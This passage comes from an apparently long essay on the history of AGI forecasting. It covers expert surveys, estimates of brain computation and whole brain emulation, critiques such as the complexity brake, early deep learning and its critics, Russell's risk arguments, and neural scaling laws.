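| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Not reported | Earliest date for simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 41% said more than 50 years, 41% said never |
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 | Unknown | Even chance of passing the Turing test; of Nobel-level research | 2040; 2045 |
| Winter Intelligence conference, 2011 | 35 | 41% | Even chance of human-level machine intelligence | Median 2050 |
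| Müller and Bostrom, AGI conference group, 2012 | 72 | 65% | Even chance of machines that can do most human professions | Median 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited group, 2013 | 29 | 29% | The same | Median 2050 |

The pessimism at AI@50 seems significant because the participants included prominent AI researchers and all the surviving members of the 1956 meeting, but much of it may have come from the wording of the question. "Every other aspect of human intelligence" could include humour, or even consciousness, and a machine might do most human jobs without either. On the same day, 46 per cent of those who answered another question expected that within 50 years people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, while only 19 per cent expected machines to simulate every aspect of intelligence by then.

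The polls at AGI-09 and Winter Intelligence are weak evidence because they were small and their respondents had chosen to attend meetings on the subject. Respondents at AGI-09 answered under their own names, while those at Winter Intelligence were anonymous and more cautious. LessWrong Wiki's *Artificial general intelligence* gives 2150 as the median date by which the Winter Intelligence respondents were 90 per cent confident of success. If people had been hiding early forecasts to protect their reputations, anonymity should have produced earlier dates. But the two polls asked different questions, and people surrounded by AGI enthusiasts may have found it more embarrassing to give a late date than an early one.

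Müller and Bostrom's poll is more useful because it put the same questions to enthusiasts and to the mainstream. They contacted everyone who had attended two linked conferences on AGI and its risks in Oxford, along with the 100 most-cited living AI researchers they could identify. They also approached participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI (43 of 88 replied) and members of the Greek AI association (26 of about 250). In all, 170 of 549 people responded. The median date for an even chance was 2048 in the philosophy group and 2050 in the Greek group. Müller and Bostrom kept the phrase "artificial general intelligence" out of the questionnaire so that nobody would associate it with a particular camp, and they avoided "human-level" because they found it provoked resistance. These choices are better evidence of a reputation problem than most personal recollections, though they show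 what two pollsters expected rather than how respondents would have reacted.

The AGI group and the most-cited researchers were only ten years apart on the date for an even chance, and five years apart on the date for a 90 per cent chance (2065 and 2070). Their average dates for an even chance were almost identical, at 2073 and 2072, because a few very late answers raised both averages. The most-cited researchers were also somewhat more optimistic than Michie's respondents in 1972, whose median answer was 50 years away. Taken at face value, these answers mean that leading researchers had some reason for ignoring the AGI community other than a belief that its goal was centuries off.

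The low response rate makes that conclusion uncertain. Seventy-one of the 100 most-cited researchers did not reply, and people who think a question is silly are less likely to answer it. Only about 15 of the 100, half of those who replied, gave 2050 or earlier. If most of the others expected a much later date, or none at all, the true median for the group would be well after 2050. Müller and Bostrom also excluded "never" answers from their medians. Across all four groups, 4 per cent answered "never" when asked when the chance would reach 50 per cent, and 16.5 per cent when asked when it would reach 90 per cent.

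The two groups disagreed more about methods and consequences. In the AGI group, 46 per cent thought whole brain emulation was among the approaches that might contribute most, while none of the most-cited researchers did. The AGI group's median estimate was a 90 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of reaching this level, compared with 50 per cent among the most-cited. On average, the AGI group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24 per cent, three times the other group's figure. This casts some doubt on Wang's description of a community that mostly expects good results, although the linked conference on risks may have attracted worried people.

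A researcher who saw a 50% chance of general AI by 2050 could still sensibly spend the next three years on a problem that had a benchmark and grant funding. Müller and Bostrom describe general AI as having become "merely a long-term guiding idea" for most research. If they are right, so few researchers joined the AGI community more because of incentives and disagreement over methods than because they thought general AI was far off.

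### Ninety-five predictions

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from a collection assembled by the Singularity Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with the risks of AI. More than a third of the predictions placed it 15 to 25 years after the date of the forecast. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, which implied that technical knowledge of AI did not help in judging how far away human-level AI was.

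The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person arrived at a prediction, in which one possible entry was an appeal to expert authority. They agreed this was an error. Their analysis therefore provides no evidence on whether experts predict better than other people.

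The clustering at 15 to 25 years still holds because it does not depend on that column. But most people in the collection chose to publish a date, and confident people are more likely to do that. Müller and Bostrom asked the most-cited researchers for forecasts in 2013, and the median date among those who answered was 37 years away.

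## 2005 to 2026: can intelligence be copied from the brain?

Whole brain emulation would be the most literal way to replicate intelligence. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, turn the scan into software, and run it on a powerful computer, where it should behave essentially like the original. The idea appealed far more to the AGI community than to leading mainstream researchers.

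In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) explain that a simulation mimics what a system does, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes. They argued that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding intelligence. The engineers would need to know the brain's parts, how the parts connect, and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. This assumes that a computer can calculate whatever in the brain affects behaviour, which a few critics dispute on mathematical grounds. Sandberg and Bostrom also thought emulation had a better-defined goal than AI, because nobody could measure how far AI was from success, whereas forecasters could at least estimate how large a computer an emulation would need.

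### How much computing does a brain do?

The human brain has about 10^11 neurons, and each has some 7,000 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Neurons send brief electrical pulses called spikes, at an average rate of perhaps one a second. If a computer does one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse, it needs

10^11 × 7,000 × 1 = 7 × 10^14

operations a second, or roughly 10^15. At ten spikes a second the answer is 7 × 10^15, and if each spike also takes 100 operations it is 7 × 10^17.

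One operation may well be too few. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this accurately.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of machines that surpass people, used a similar method. In Edge's *The Singularity*, an interview from the early 2000s, he estimated that the brain does 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, or 200 for each of its 100 trillion connections. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* uses 10^16. Kurzweil told Edge that $1,000 would buy as much computing as the brain does in about twenty years. This was too optimistic. In 2020 a chip that did 10^14 operations a second cost about $10,000, so $1,000 bought roughly a two-thousandth of what he expected.

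That price is based on the most careful estimate so far, Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. Models of the brain's mechanisms suggested that 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second would be enough. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was less than a 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21.

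Another method takes a task that both a machine and part of the brain can do, such as recognising images, and scales up the machine's computing to estimate the whole brain's. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes one such comparison, according to which a machine doing 10^15 operations a second exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. Carlsmith gives these comparisons less weight, partly because nobody knows exactly what the visual part of the brain does.

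Physics sets a rough upper limit on the brain's computation. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations per second than that. Carlsmith doesn't regard this argument as airtight, but he thinks it unlikely that matching the brain would require more.

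All these figures are for the computing needed to run a finished system, and creating one can take far more. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that used about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and about 10^19, a billion times as many, during training. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do about 4 × 10^17 operations a second, more than the top of his main range, but nobody knew what software to run on it to get human intelligence.

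### More detail, more computing

An emulation has to reproduce the brain's mechanism, so the computing power it needs depends on how much biological detail it must include. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated this for several levels of detail.

| What the model tracks | Operations a second | Reached by 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | Yes, by a single AI chip |
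| Each neuron's spikes and the state of its synapses | 10^18 | Yes, by the largest supercomputers |
| Voltages and currents in each part of every neuron | 10^22 | No |
| The same, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | No |
| The movements of single molecules | 10^43 | No |

The estimates are rough. Multiplying the figures that Sandberg and Bostrom give for the second row produces 10^19, ten times their stated total.

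El Capitan, an American supercomputer, reached about 1.8 × 10^18 operations a second in 2025. A data centre with 400,000 recent AI chips can reach about 10^21 if low-precision arithmetic is good enough, which is still only a tenth of what the third row requires. Memory is a separate limit. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the second row would take 8,000 terabytes, and El Capitan has a little over 5,000. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the strengths of his simulated synapses, so he had his program regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

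An informal poll at the Oxford workshop behind the roadmap found a consensus that emulation would need a level of detail between the second row and the fourth. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the third row was enough, human emulations should be possible before mid-century. Their hardware forecasts have had mixed results. They expected the second row's 10^18 to cost $1 million by 2019 if supercomputers kept improving at their recent pace, or by 2042 if they improved at the slower pace of ordinary computers. El Capitan still cost about $600 million in 2024.

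The right row depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Engineers can emulate an old computer by tracking its 0s and 1s, because small voltage fluctuations don't turn one into the other. They can't ignore the small details of a turbulent fluid, because tiny eddies alter the large ones. Emulating the brain is feasible only if it, like the computer, has a scale below which the details can be ignored.

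The fourth row, at 10^25, is over a thousand times the upper limit estimated from the brain's energy supply. A computer has to calculate, step by step, the chemistry that happens naturally in the brain. Most of the computation in the lower rows therefore goes into imitating cells, and a machine that did the brain's job in another way would not need it.

### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil in the essay "The Singularity Isn't Near". Kurzweil had predicted that by about 2045 machines would have improved themselves so far that nobody could foresee what came next. Allen and Greaves accepted that this might happen one day, but thought it would take a very long time.

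Allen and Greaves argued by elimination, according to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. People could get that software by understanding the brain scientifically, by duplicating a brain, or by creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these would succeed by 2045.

One argument against copying intelligence from the brain is the "complexity brake": as scientists look more deeply into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep extending their theories. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* reproduces a passage that compares the brain with computer memory. Memory consists of billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution and the environment have refined every brain circuit individually, so the work gets harder as researchers learn more. *Existential risk from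 AI* collects other passages arguing that breakthroughs arrive irregularly and that neuroscience doesn't speed up just because computers do.

They compared the second route to simulating a bird's flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy. The diagram would not be enough without knowledge of how the parts work together. They argued against building something from scratch because existing AI programs were brittle, the same fault McCarthy had found in expert systems.

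Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* describes an argument by Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who worked at the brain institute Allen had founded. The time needed to analyse a system grows explosively with the number of parts that can interact, and in Koch's example the visual part of the cortex alone has 2 million neurons. Even if researchers check only pairs of neurons, there are about 2 × 10^12 to check. The work shrinks if the neurons form modules. With 1,000 separate modules of 2,000 neurons each, there are about 2 × 10^9 pairs inside modules and half a million pairs of modules, roughly a thousandth of the original number. If the modules are also identical, studying one of them means checking only about 2 million pairs.

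So the brake is much weaker if the brain repeats a few designs than if every circuit is different. It also doesn't hold for all of science. A reader of Kling's post pointed out that the world had looked hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it.

### The argument from the genome

Kurzweil replied to Allen and Greaves that the brain could not be as they described it, because the genome is too small to specify such a brain. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so each letter takes 2 bits and the whole genome takes about 750 million bytes. Much of it is repetition, and Kurzweil put its compressed size at 50 million bytes. He had used the same argument for years, and an earlier version, *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge, put the compressed size at 23 million bytes.

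Naming one of the brain's 10^11 neurons takes 37 bits, so listing the targets of its 100 trillion connections would take about 460 trillion bytes, roughly nine million times the size of the compressed genome. Genes can't contain such a list. In Kurzweil's view, they specify processes that start with random connections and then organise themselves. He also noted that the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times.

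The biologist PZ Myers had attacked this argument in 2010. In his first post, which Gizmodo carried as *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, he wrote that the brain unfolds through interactions among a few hundred billion cells, and that biologists understand only a tiny fraction of them. Deriving a brain from the genome would, he argued, require simulating all of that development. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed this and was only estimating the complexity of the design. Myers (2010) replied in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* that the information in a seed puts no upper bound on the complexity of what grows from it. Similarly, counting the transistors in a processor doesn't measure the information in all the software people run on it. Myers also denied that the cortex repeats identical modules. He said its neurons share a basic form, but each is unique,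 and the genome doesn't specify the differences.

Both men are partly right, but they are measuring different things. Kurzweil measures the length of the shortest set of instructions, which is the same idea as Legg and Hutter's *K*. Evolution can't have stored a separate design for every connection, so the innate part of the brain's design is compact. But instructions are only short relative to a machine that can carry them out, and here that machine is a living embryo. Replacing it with a computer would mean simulating the chemistry of development, and that kind of detail is why the lower rows of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates require so much computation. Experience also adds information after birth. Allen and Greaves had mentioned the environment alongside evolution, so Kurzweil's reply did not fully answer their claim.

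Myers's objection is decisive against any plan to copy an adult brain with little effort. It matters less to someone designing a machine that learns, because they only have to supply the starting design and the machine can learn the rest from data. On that reading, the genome's small size is mildly encouraging for AI.

### A wiring map is not a working model

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete map of the connections between them, now called a connectome. Computing power stopped being an obstacle long ago. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that computers could already simulate the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies, all much larger than the worm's. Volunteers in the OpenWorm project have been working on a digital worm since 2011, but nobody has yet built one that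 reproduces the animal's full range of behaviour.

A wiring map leaves out most of what determines how a circuit behaves. Suppose neuron A sends signals to B and C, and C also sends signals to B. B fires when A does if C excites it, but may stay silent if C inhibits it, and the map is the same in both cases. If each of 20 connections could be excitatory or inhibitory, one map fits 2^20 circuits, or about a million, even ignoring the strength of the connections. Biologists can narrow down the possibilities from the chemicals a neuron uses, but to predict the circuit's behavior they also need to know how each cell responds to its inputs and how its synapses change with experience.

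In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, measuring more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from what the wiring map predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

Even complete data about a system may not be enough to understand it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in their 2017 paper "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors used in home computers of the 1970s and 1980s. The simulated chip ran three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. Jonas and Kording treated each game as a behaviour and analysed the chip with standard neuroscience methods.

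Jonas and Kording first removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study injuries to parts of the brain. Removing some of them stopped one game, such as Donkey Kong, and left the others running. It would be wrong to conclude that those transistors were specific to Donkey Kong, because a transistor is a simple switch and nothing in the chip is specific to that game. They also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest point on the screen, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it. Other analyses found patterns in the chip's activity but didn't reveal how it processes information in stages, which its designers could have explained.

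The test is good evidence that more data won't automatically lead to understanding, and it supports the complexity brake. But a brain differs from a chip, and methods that fail on one might do better on the other. The experiment also illustrates Sandberg and Bostrom's case for emulation. Enthusiasts had photographed a real 6502, traced its wires and built the simulation that Jonas and Kording used, which ran the games successfully. They could do this because transistors are well understood. Neurons aren't yet understood well enough for the brain's wiring to be used in the same way.

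### What the brain projects promised and delivered

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, with a supercomputer from IBM. He wanted to build brains from the bottom up, with biologically detailed neurons, and in 2009 he said that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. The same year, IBM researchers announced that they had simulated a network with more neurons than a cat's cortex. Markram accused them of deceiving the public, because their neurons were simple points without the structure of real cells.

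Blue Brain's main result, in 2015, was a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of young rat cortex, with 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The model reproduced several patterns of activity that experimenters had seen in living tissue. It had no body and no task to perform, and a human brain has about three million times as many neurons. The project ended in 2024, and other laboratories use its software and data.

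In 2013 the European Union backed a larger plan, the Human Brain Project, which Markram also led. It was worth up to €1 billion over ten years, and its headline goal was to simulate the whole human brain. The next year hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management. A mediation committee largely agreed with them, and in 2015 the project replaced its leadership and moved towards building shared tools. When it ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million. It had produced detailed brain atlases, a research computing platform and thousands of papers, but it had not simulated a whole human brain.

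The project is evidence that ambition did not always lose researchers support. Markram's promises were far bolder than anything mainstream AI researchers were putting in grant proposals, and they helped him win one of the largest awards in the history of neuroscience. His colleagues revolted after the award was made. He also promised a brain rather than an artificial intelligence, which may have made it easier for a government to fund the work as medicine and biology.

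### Flies, mice and the state of the art in 2026

Scientists have made much more progress in mapping brains than in modelling them. In October 2024 FlyWire, a consortium of hundreds of scientists, published the connectome, or wiring map, of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned most of it into a simple working model. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total, which decays over time, crosses a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of the signal, and the chemical that the sending neuron probably uses determines whether the signal excites or inhibits the receiving neuron.

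When Shiu's team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed became active. The model also predicted which neurons take part in grooming the antennae, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of its predictions. This is striking because the model gives all neurons the same basic properties, and it suggests that for some reflexes the wiring largely determines the response. The model does not learn, and it leaves out hormones, internal states such as hunger, and the chemical signals that caused problems with the worm. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a version of the model to a simulated fly body, which walked and groomed. However, the engineers had to choose which output neurons steered the body, and separate software moved the legs, so the demonstration is weaker evidence of emulation than it appeared.

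Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, wrote in 1979 that it was no use asking for the impossible, such as the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons. In April 2025 a consortium called MICrONS came close. Its scientists recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same cubic millimetre. They found more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. Crick's example shows the risk of calling a task impossible because it is complex. But the human brain has more than a million times that volume, and people are still correcting the computer's tracing of the mouse's neurons. At the resolution Sandberg and Bostrom recommended, images of a whole human brain would fill about a billion terabytes.

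Simulations have grown too. In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and Japanese universities presented a model of the entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, running on the supercomputer Fugaku. It reproduces the cortex's cell types and general layout, but its connections are based on averages rather than on any one mouse, and its synapses don't learn. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had earlier simulated 86 billion very simple neurons, about as many as a human brain has. The model's overall activity closely matched brain scans because they had fitted it to those scans, and it could not hold a conversation.

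The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reviews progress since Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap in recording brain activity, mapping the brain's wiring and building models. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which relies mainly on that report, divides the remaining problem into two largely independent parts, scanning and "functionalization", which means turning a scan into a model that runs like the original. Functionalization has proved hard even for the worm, though scientists finished most of the scanning decades ago. By late 2026 nobody had emulated a mouse, let alone a person.

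### Function without the mechanism

Allen and Greaves were right that a diagram of a bird is not enough to simulate its flight. But people built aeroplanes without simulating birds, by working out how to get lift and thrust from simpler parts. Carlsmith similarly notes that the most efficient ways to do a task need not resemble the brain's.

In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), Koch calls the brain the most complex piece of active matter in the known universe, and the historian of science Matthew Cobb says of artificial neural networks that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". Yet the MICrONS scientists trained such a network on recordings of the mouse's neurons, and it predicted well how they would respond to new videos, without a map of the synapses.

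This reply doesn't refute the complexity argument against emulating a human brain soon. The failures with the worm and the modest results of two large brain projects support that argument well. The argument is much weaker against AI in general. Allen and Greaves had claimed that nobody could write the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, so understanding can't be strictly necessary, but evolution had hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals. In 2011 it was still unclear whether engineers could do it much faster.

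The brain could still contain some mechanism that intelligence needs and that simpler machines lack, such as one for learning rapidly from a few examples or for continuing to learn throughout life. But a critic who makes this argument has to show that machines fail at a particular ability and explain why they will go on failing, and the number of synapses in the brain isn't enough to do that. The difficulty of copying a brain also doesn't explain why the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's poll put human-level AI decades away, because none of those who replied expected emulation to be the way to get there.

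## 2010 to 2022: deep learning succeeds and most still call AGI distant

In 2012 an artificial neural network, a type of program loosely inspired by the brain, changed how most AI researchers worked. It won ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs had to identify the main object in a photograph from 1,000 categories. A program could give five answers per photograph and was marked wrong only if all five were incorrect. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the winning network, later known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

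AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. The team trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs, in batches. After each batch, the backpropagation algorithm calculated how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and the program adjusted every parameter slightly to reduce it. Hinton and two colleagues had made backpropagation well known in 1986. By 2012 researchers had far more labelled photographs, and graphics cards fast enough to train a network on them in under a week.

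The result changed researchers' methods but not their aims. ImageNet was the same sort of competition as DARPA had introduced for speech, and other researchers responded by training deep networks for their own benchmarks. AlexNet could only sort photographs into categories, more than a hundred of which were dog breeds. Still, it was better evidence of progress towards AGI than Deep Blue's chess victory, because the method carried over to other tasks. Around the same time and over the next few years, deep networks also took the lead in speech recognition and translation. But each trained network was narrow, so engineers had to collect new data and train another one for the next task.

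### Two companies with a general aim

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the stated goal of building general intelligence. They tested their methods on games, and in 2015 they reported that one learning program, given only the picture on the screen and the score, had reached at least 75 per cent of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 Atari video games. The learning method was fairly general, since the program used the same settings for every game, but DeepMind had to train a new network for each one, and each network could play only the game it was trained on.

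OpenAI launched in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion from Elon Musk and other backers. Its founders called existing systems impressive but narrow. They expected machines to eventually match people on virtually every intellectual task, but thought it was hard to predict when.

Legg later recalled that people at conferences were still rolling their eyes at AGI in 2010. Altman said in a 2023 interview that when OpenAI announced its goal, an eminent scientist at a large industrial laboratory privately told reporters that talk of AGI was ridiculous. Both men have an interest in a story about doubters being wrong. The stigma can't have been very strong by then, because *Nature* published DeepMind's work on Atari games, Google bought the company in 2014, and Sutskever left Google to become OpenAI's research director. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, even described a respectable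 form of the ambition. McKinsey's *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence* quotes him as calling it a "sweet spot" when research aims at human-level intelligence but is grounded firmly enough in science and engineering to produce real progress.

The two companies are good evidence that money mattered. Their founders didn't need a grant committee's approval, and first-rate researchers joined once private backers funded work on general intelligence. But the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* found that most AI research and development still dealt with narrow AI. Even Hassabis, who led one of the companies, doubted that deep networks alone would be enough, according to a December 2018 report excerpted in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*.

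### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave the best-known statement of the mainstream view. He had helped organise a workshop on human-level intelligence in the previous decade, so he was not hostile to the subject. By 2015 he was chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu and tired of questions about machines wiping out humanity. He told Splinter, in *The case against killer robots*, that he saw no "realistic path" to that outcome from the technology he and others were working on. A year later he told a conference that worrying about killer robots was like "worrying about overpopulation on Mars", as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. In a written answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that nobody had landed on Mars yet.

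In 2017, Ng said that AI might take hundreds or thousands of years to become sentient, if it ever did, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). Sentience is a separate question from AGI, so this was not an AGI forecast. He came closer to one at a later event, reported in VentureBeat's *AI expert*, when he said he saw no clear path for AI to surpass human-level intelligence, citing his experience building and shipping AI products.

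He learned a lot about the systems of the time from that experience. Almost all the economic value of deep learning came from networks trained on labelled examples, and he said companies had to customise AI for each business. But the fact that an engineer can't see a path from today's products to general intelligence is weak evidence about how long it will take to find one.

The most official statement came from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which grew out of Horvitz's Asilomar panel. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a panel of seventeen experts, including Rodney Brooks, wrote that no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible". They found no "general purpose" AI in any of the approaches they considered, and noted that each application took years of specialised research.

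The panel described existing systems accurately but gave no argument for "probably even possible". It also wrote that a calculator and a human brain differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but not in kind. If that is right, it is hard to see why machines would stop at the human level. The panel was responding to films in its sentence about robots, and its study looked ahead only to 2030. Even so, its outlook has proved poor. The panel expected self-driving vehicles to be commonplace soon, yet in 2026 driverless taxis still served only some cities, while hundreds of millions of people were using language models that would attempt almost any written task.

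The panel also wrote that funders had traditionally underinvested in AI research without commercial applications. It warned that public fear could slow the field's development or drive it underground, and that poorly informed regulation would be a "tragic mistake". Researchers in the 1990s had avoided grand claims because they might look foolish, and by 2016 they had the additional reason that the public might believe such claims.

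### Brooks's errors and Moore's engineers

Brooks (2017) gave fuller reasons than the panel had. *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, published that September, listed seven mistakes that he thought led people to expect too much too soon. MIT Technology Review published a shorter version as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*.

One mistake was to confuse performance with competence, which Brooks had already written about in *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (2015). If a stranger says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, listeners can assume that the stranger also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a person can eat one. A program that produced the same caption in 2017 had none of this knowledge, but people who heard about the caption assumed that it did.

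Another mistake was "exponentialism", the belief that a rising curve will keep rising. Brooks used to show sponsors how much storage a $400 iPod had. It rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, and at that pace it would have reached 160,000 by 2017. The best iPhone that year had 256, because customers had no use for more. Brooks thought people were making the same mistake about deep learning, whose success had taken 30 years and was "an isolated event". He wrote that there could be others, but that no law determined how often.

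The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that AGI research was mostly stuck on the problems of reasoning and common sense that had troubled AI for at least 50 years. Reputation and money don't explain this judgement very well, because Brooks was famous, had companies of his own, and wrote that the hope of AGI had always been his motivation.

The distinction between performance and competence was sound and is still useful, but Brooks's example dated quickly. By 2023 a single system could caption the photograph and answer most of his questions about it. The iPod comparison was weaker from the start, because demand for more pocket storage ran out, and nobody had shown that demand for better AI would too. Brooks has not changed his general view. In January 2025 he still denied that AI was about to replace programmers or scientists (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

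In 2018, Axios' *AI researchers are halting work on human-like machines* quoted Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying, "We have pretty much stopped trying to mirror human thinking out of the box." He said researchers were concentrating on engineering with what they already had, which he expected to bring big advances without further breakthroughs. The headline goes further than Moore did, because researchers can stop imitating human thinking and still hope to match what it achieves. But Moore was plainly describing a field that was applying its discoveries and had little interest in a general machine. Even Hinton, whose network had started the boom, had said the previous September that researchers needed to start over.

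### Russell's replies

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook, thought many of his colleagues were reasoning badly. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he went through their arguments for not worrying about superintelligent machines. An article based on one chapter was titled *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Several of the arguments were also reasons for paying no attention to general intelligence at all.

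Some objections were easy to answer. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Russell replied that arithmetic is not intelligence.

Russell gave a more serious reply to the claim that superhuman AI is impossible, with the Stanford panel as his main target. He compared its members to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He also recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day of reading about Rutherford's dismissal. The story shows that a leading expert can be wrong about what is possible just before someone finds the way, but not that this is common. AI's history has at least as many examples of experts who expected success too soon.

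Other colleagues said it was too soon to worry. Russell asked whether people who detected an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 50 years would wait 49 before doing anything. Time's *Stuart Russell* retells another of his comparisons, in which aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an automatic out-of-office reply. He thought Ng's Mars analogy failed because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies were spending heavily on more capable AI. He wrote that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

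This is a good answer to Ng's conclusion, but it doesn't dispute his estimate of how far away AGI was. Russell himself thought AGI still required several conceptual breakthroughs. He and Ng disagreed less about how hard AGI was than about what to do if it was decades away. The same disagreement arose in 2016, when Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the Stanford panel, described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, that a catastrophe can be worth preventing even if most experts expect it to be more than 25 years away.

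Russell suspected that some of his colleagues were defensive because they took any mention of risk as an attack on AI. The Stanford panel's warnings about fear and regulation make his suspicion plausible, but his colleagues' arguments could be sound even if he was right about their motives.

### Scaling laws

Brooks had written that no law governed progress in AI. Three years later, a group at OpenAI published something close to one, although it applied only to a narrow measure. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in web text.

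The researchers measured each model's average loss over a large amount of text it had not seen. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. The loss is 2.3 if that probability was 0.1, and 1.6 if it was 0.2.

The average loss *L* fell along a smooth curve as the number of parameters *N* grew, provided the model had enough data:

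*L* = (8.8 × 10^13 / *N*)^0.076

A relationship of this form, with a fixed exponent, is called a power law. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the bracket is about 58,700, and raising it to the power 0.076 gives a predicted loss of 2.30. For a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's next language model, GPT-3, the bracket is about 503 and the predicted loss is 1.60. So a model 117 times as large should have a loss about 30 per cent lower, and the probability it typically gives to the right token should rise from about 10 to 20 per cent. GPT-3's actual loss was somewhat different, partly because OpenAI trained it on a different and limited collection of text.

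Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of data and computation when each was the only limit. The last two columns here follow from their exponents.

| What increases | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Increase needed to halve the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | About 9,100 times |
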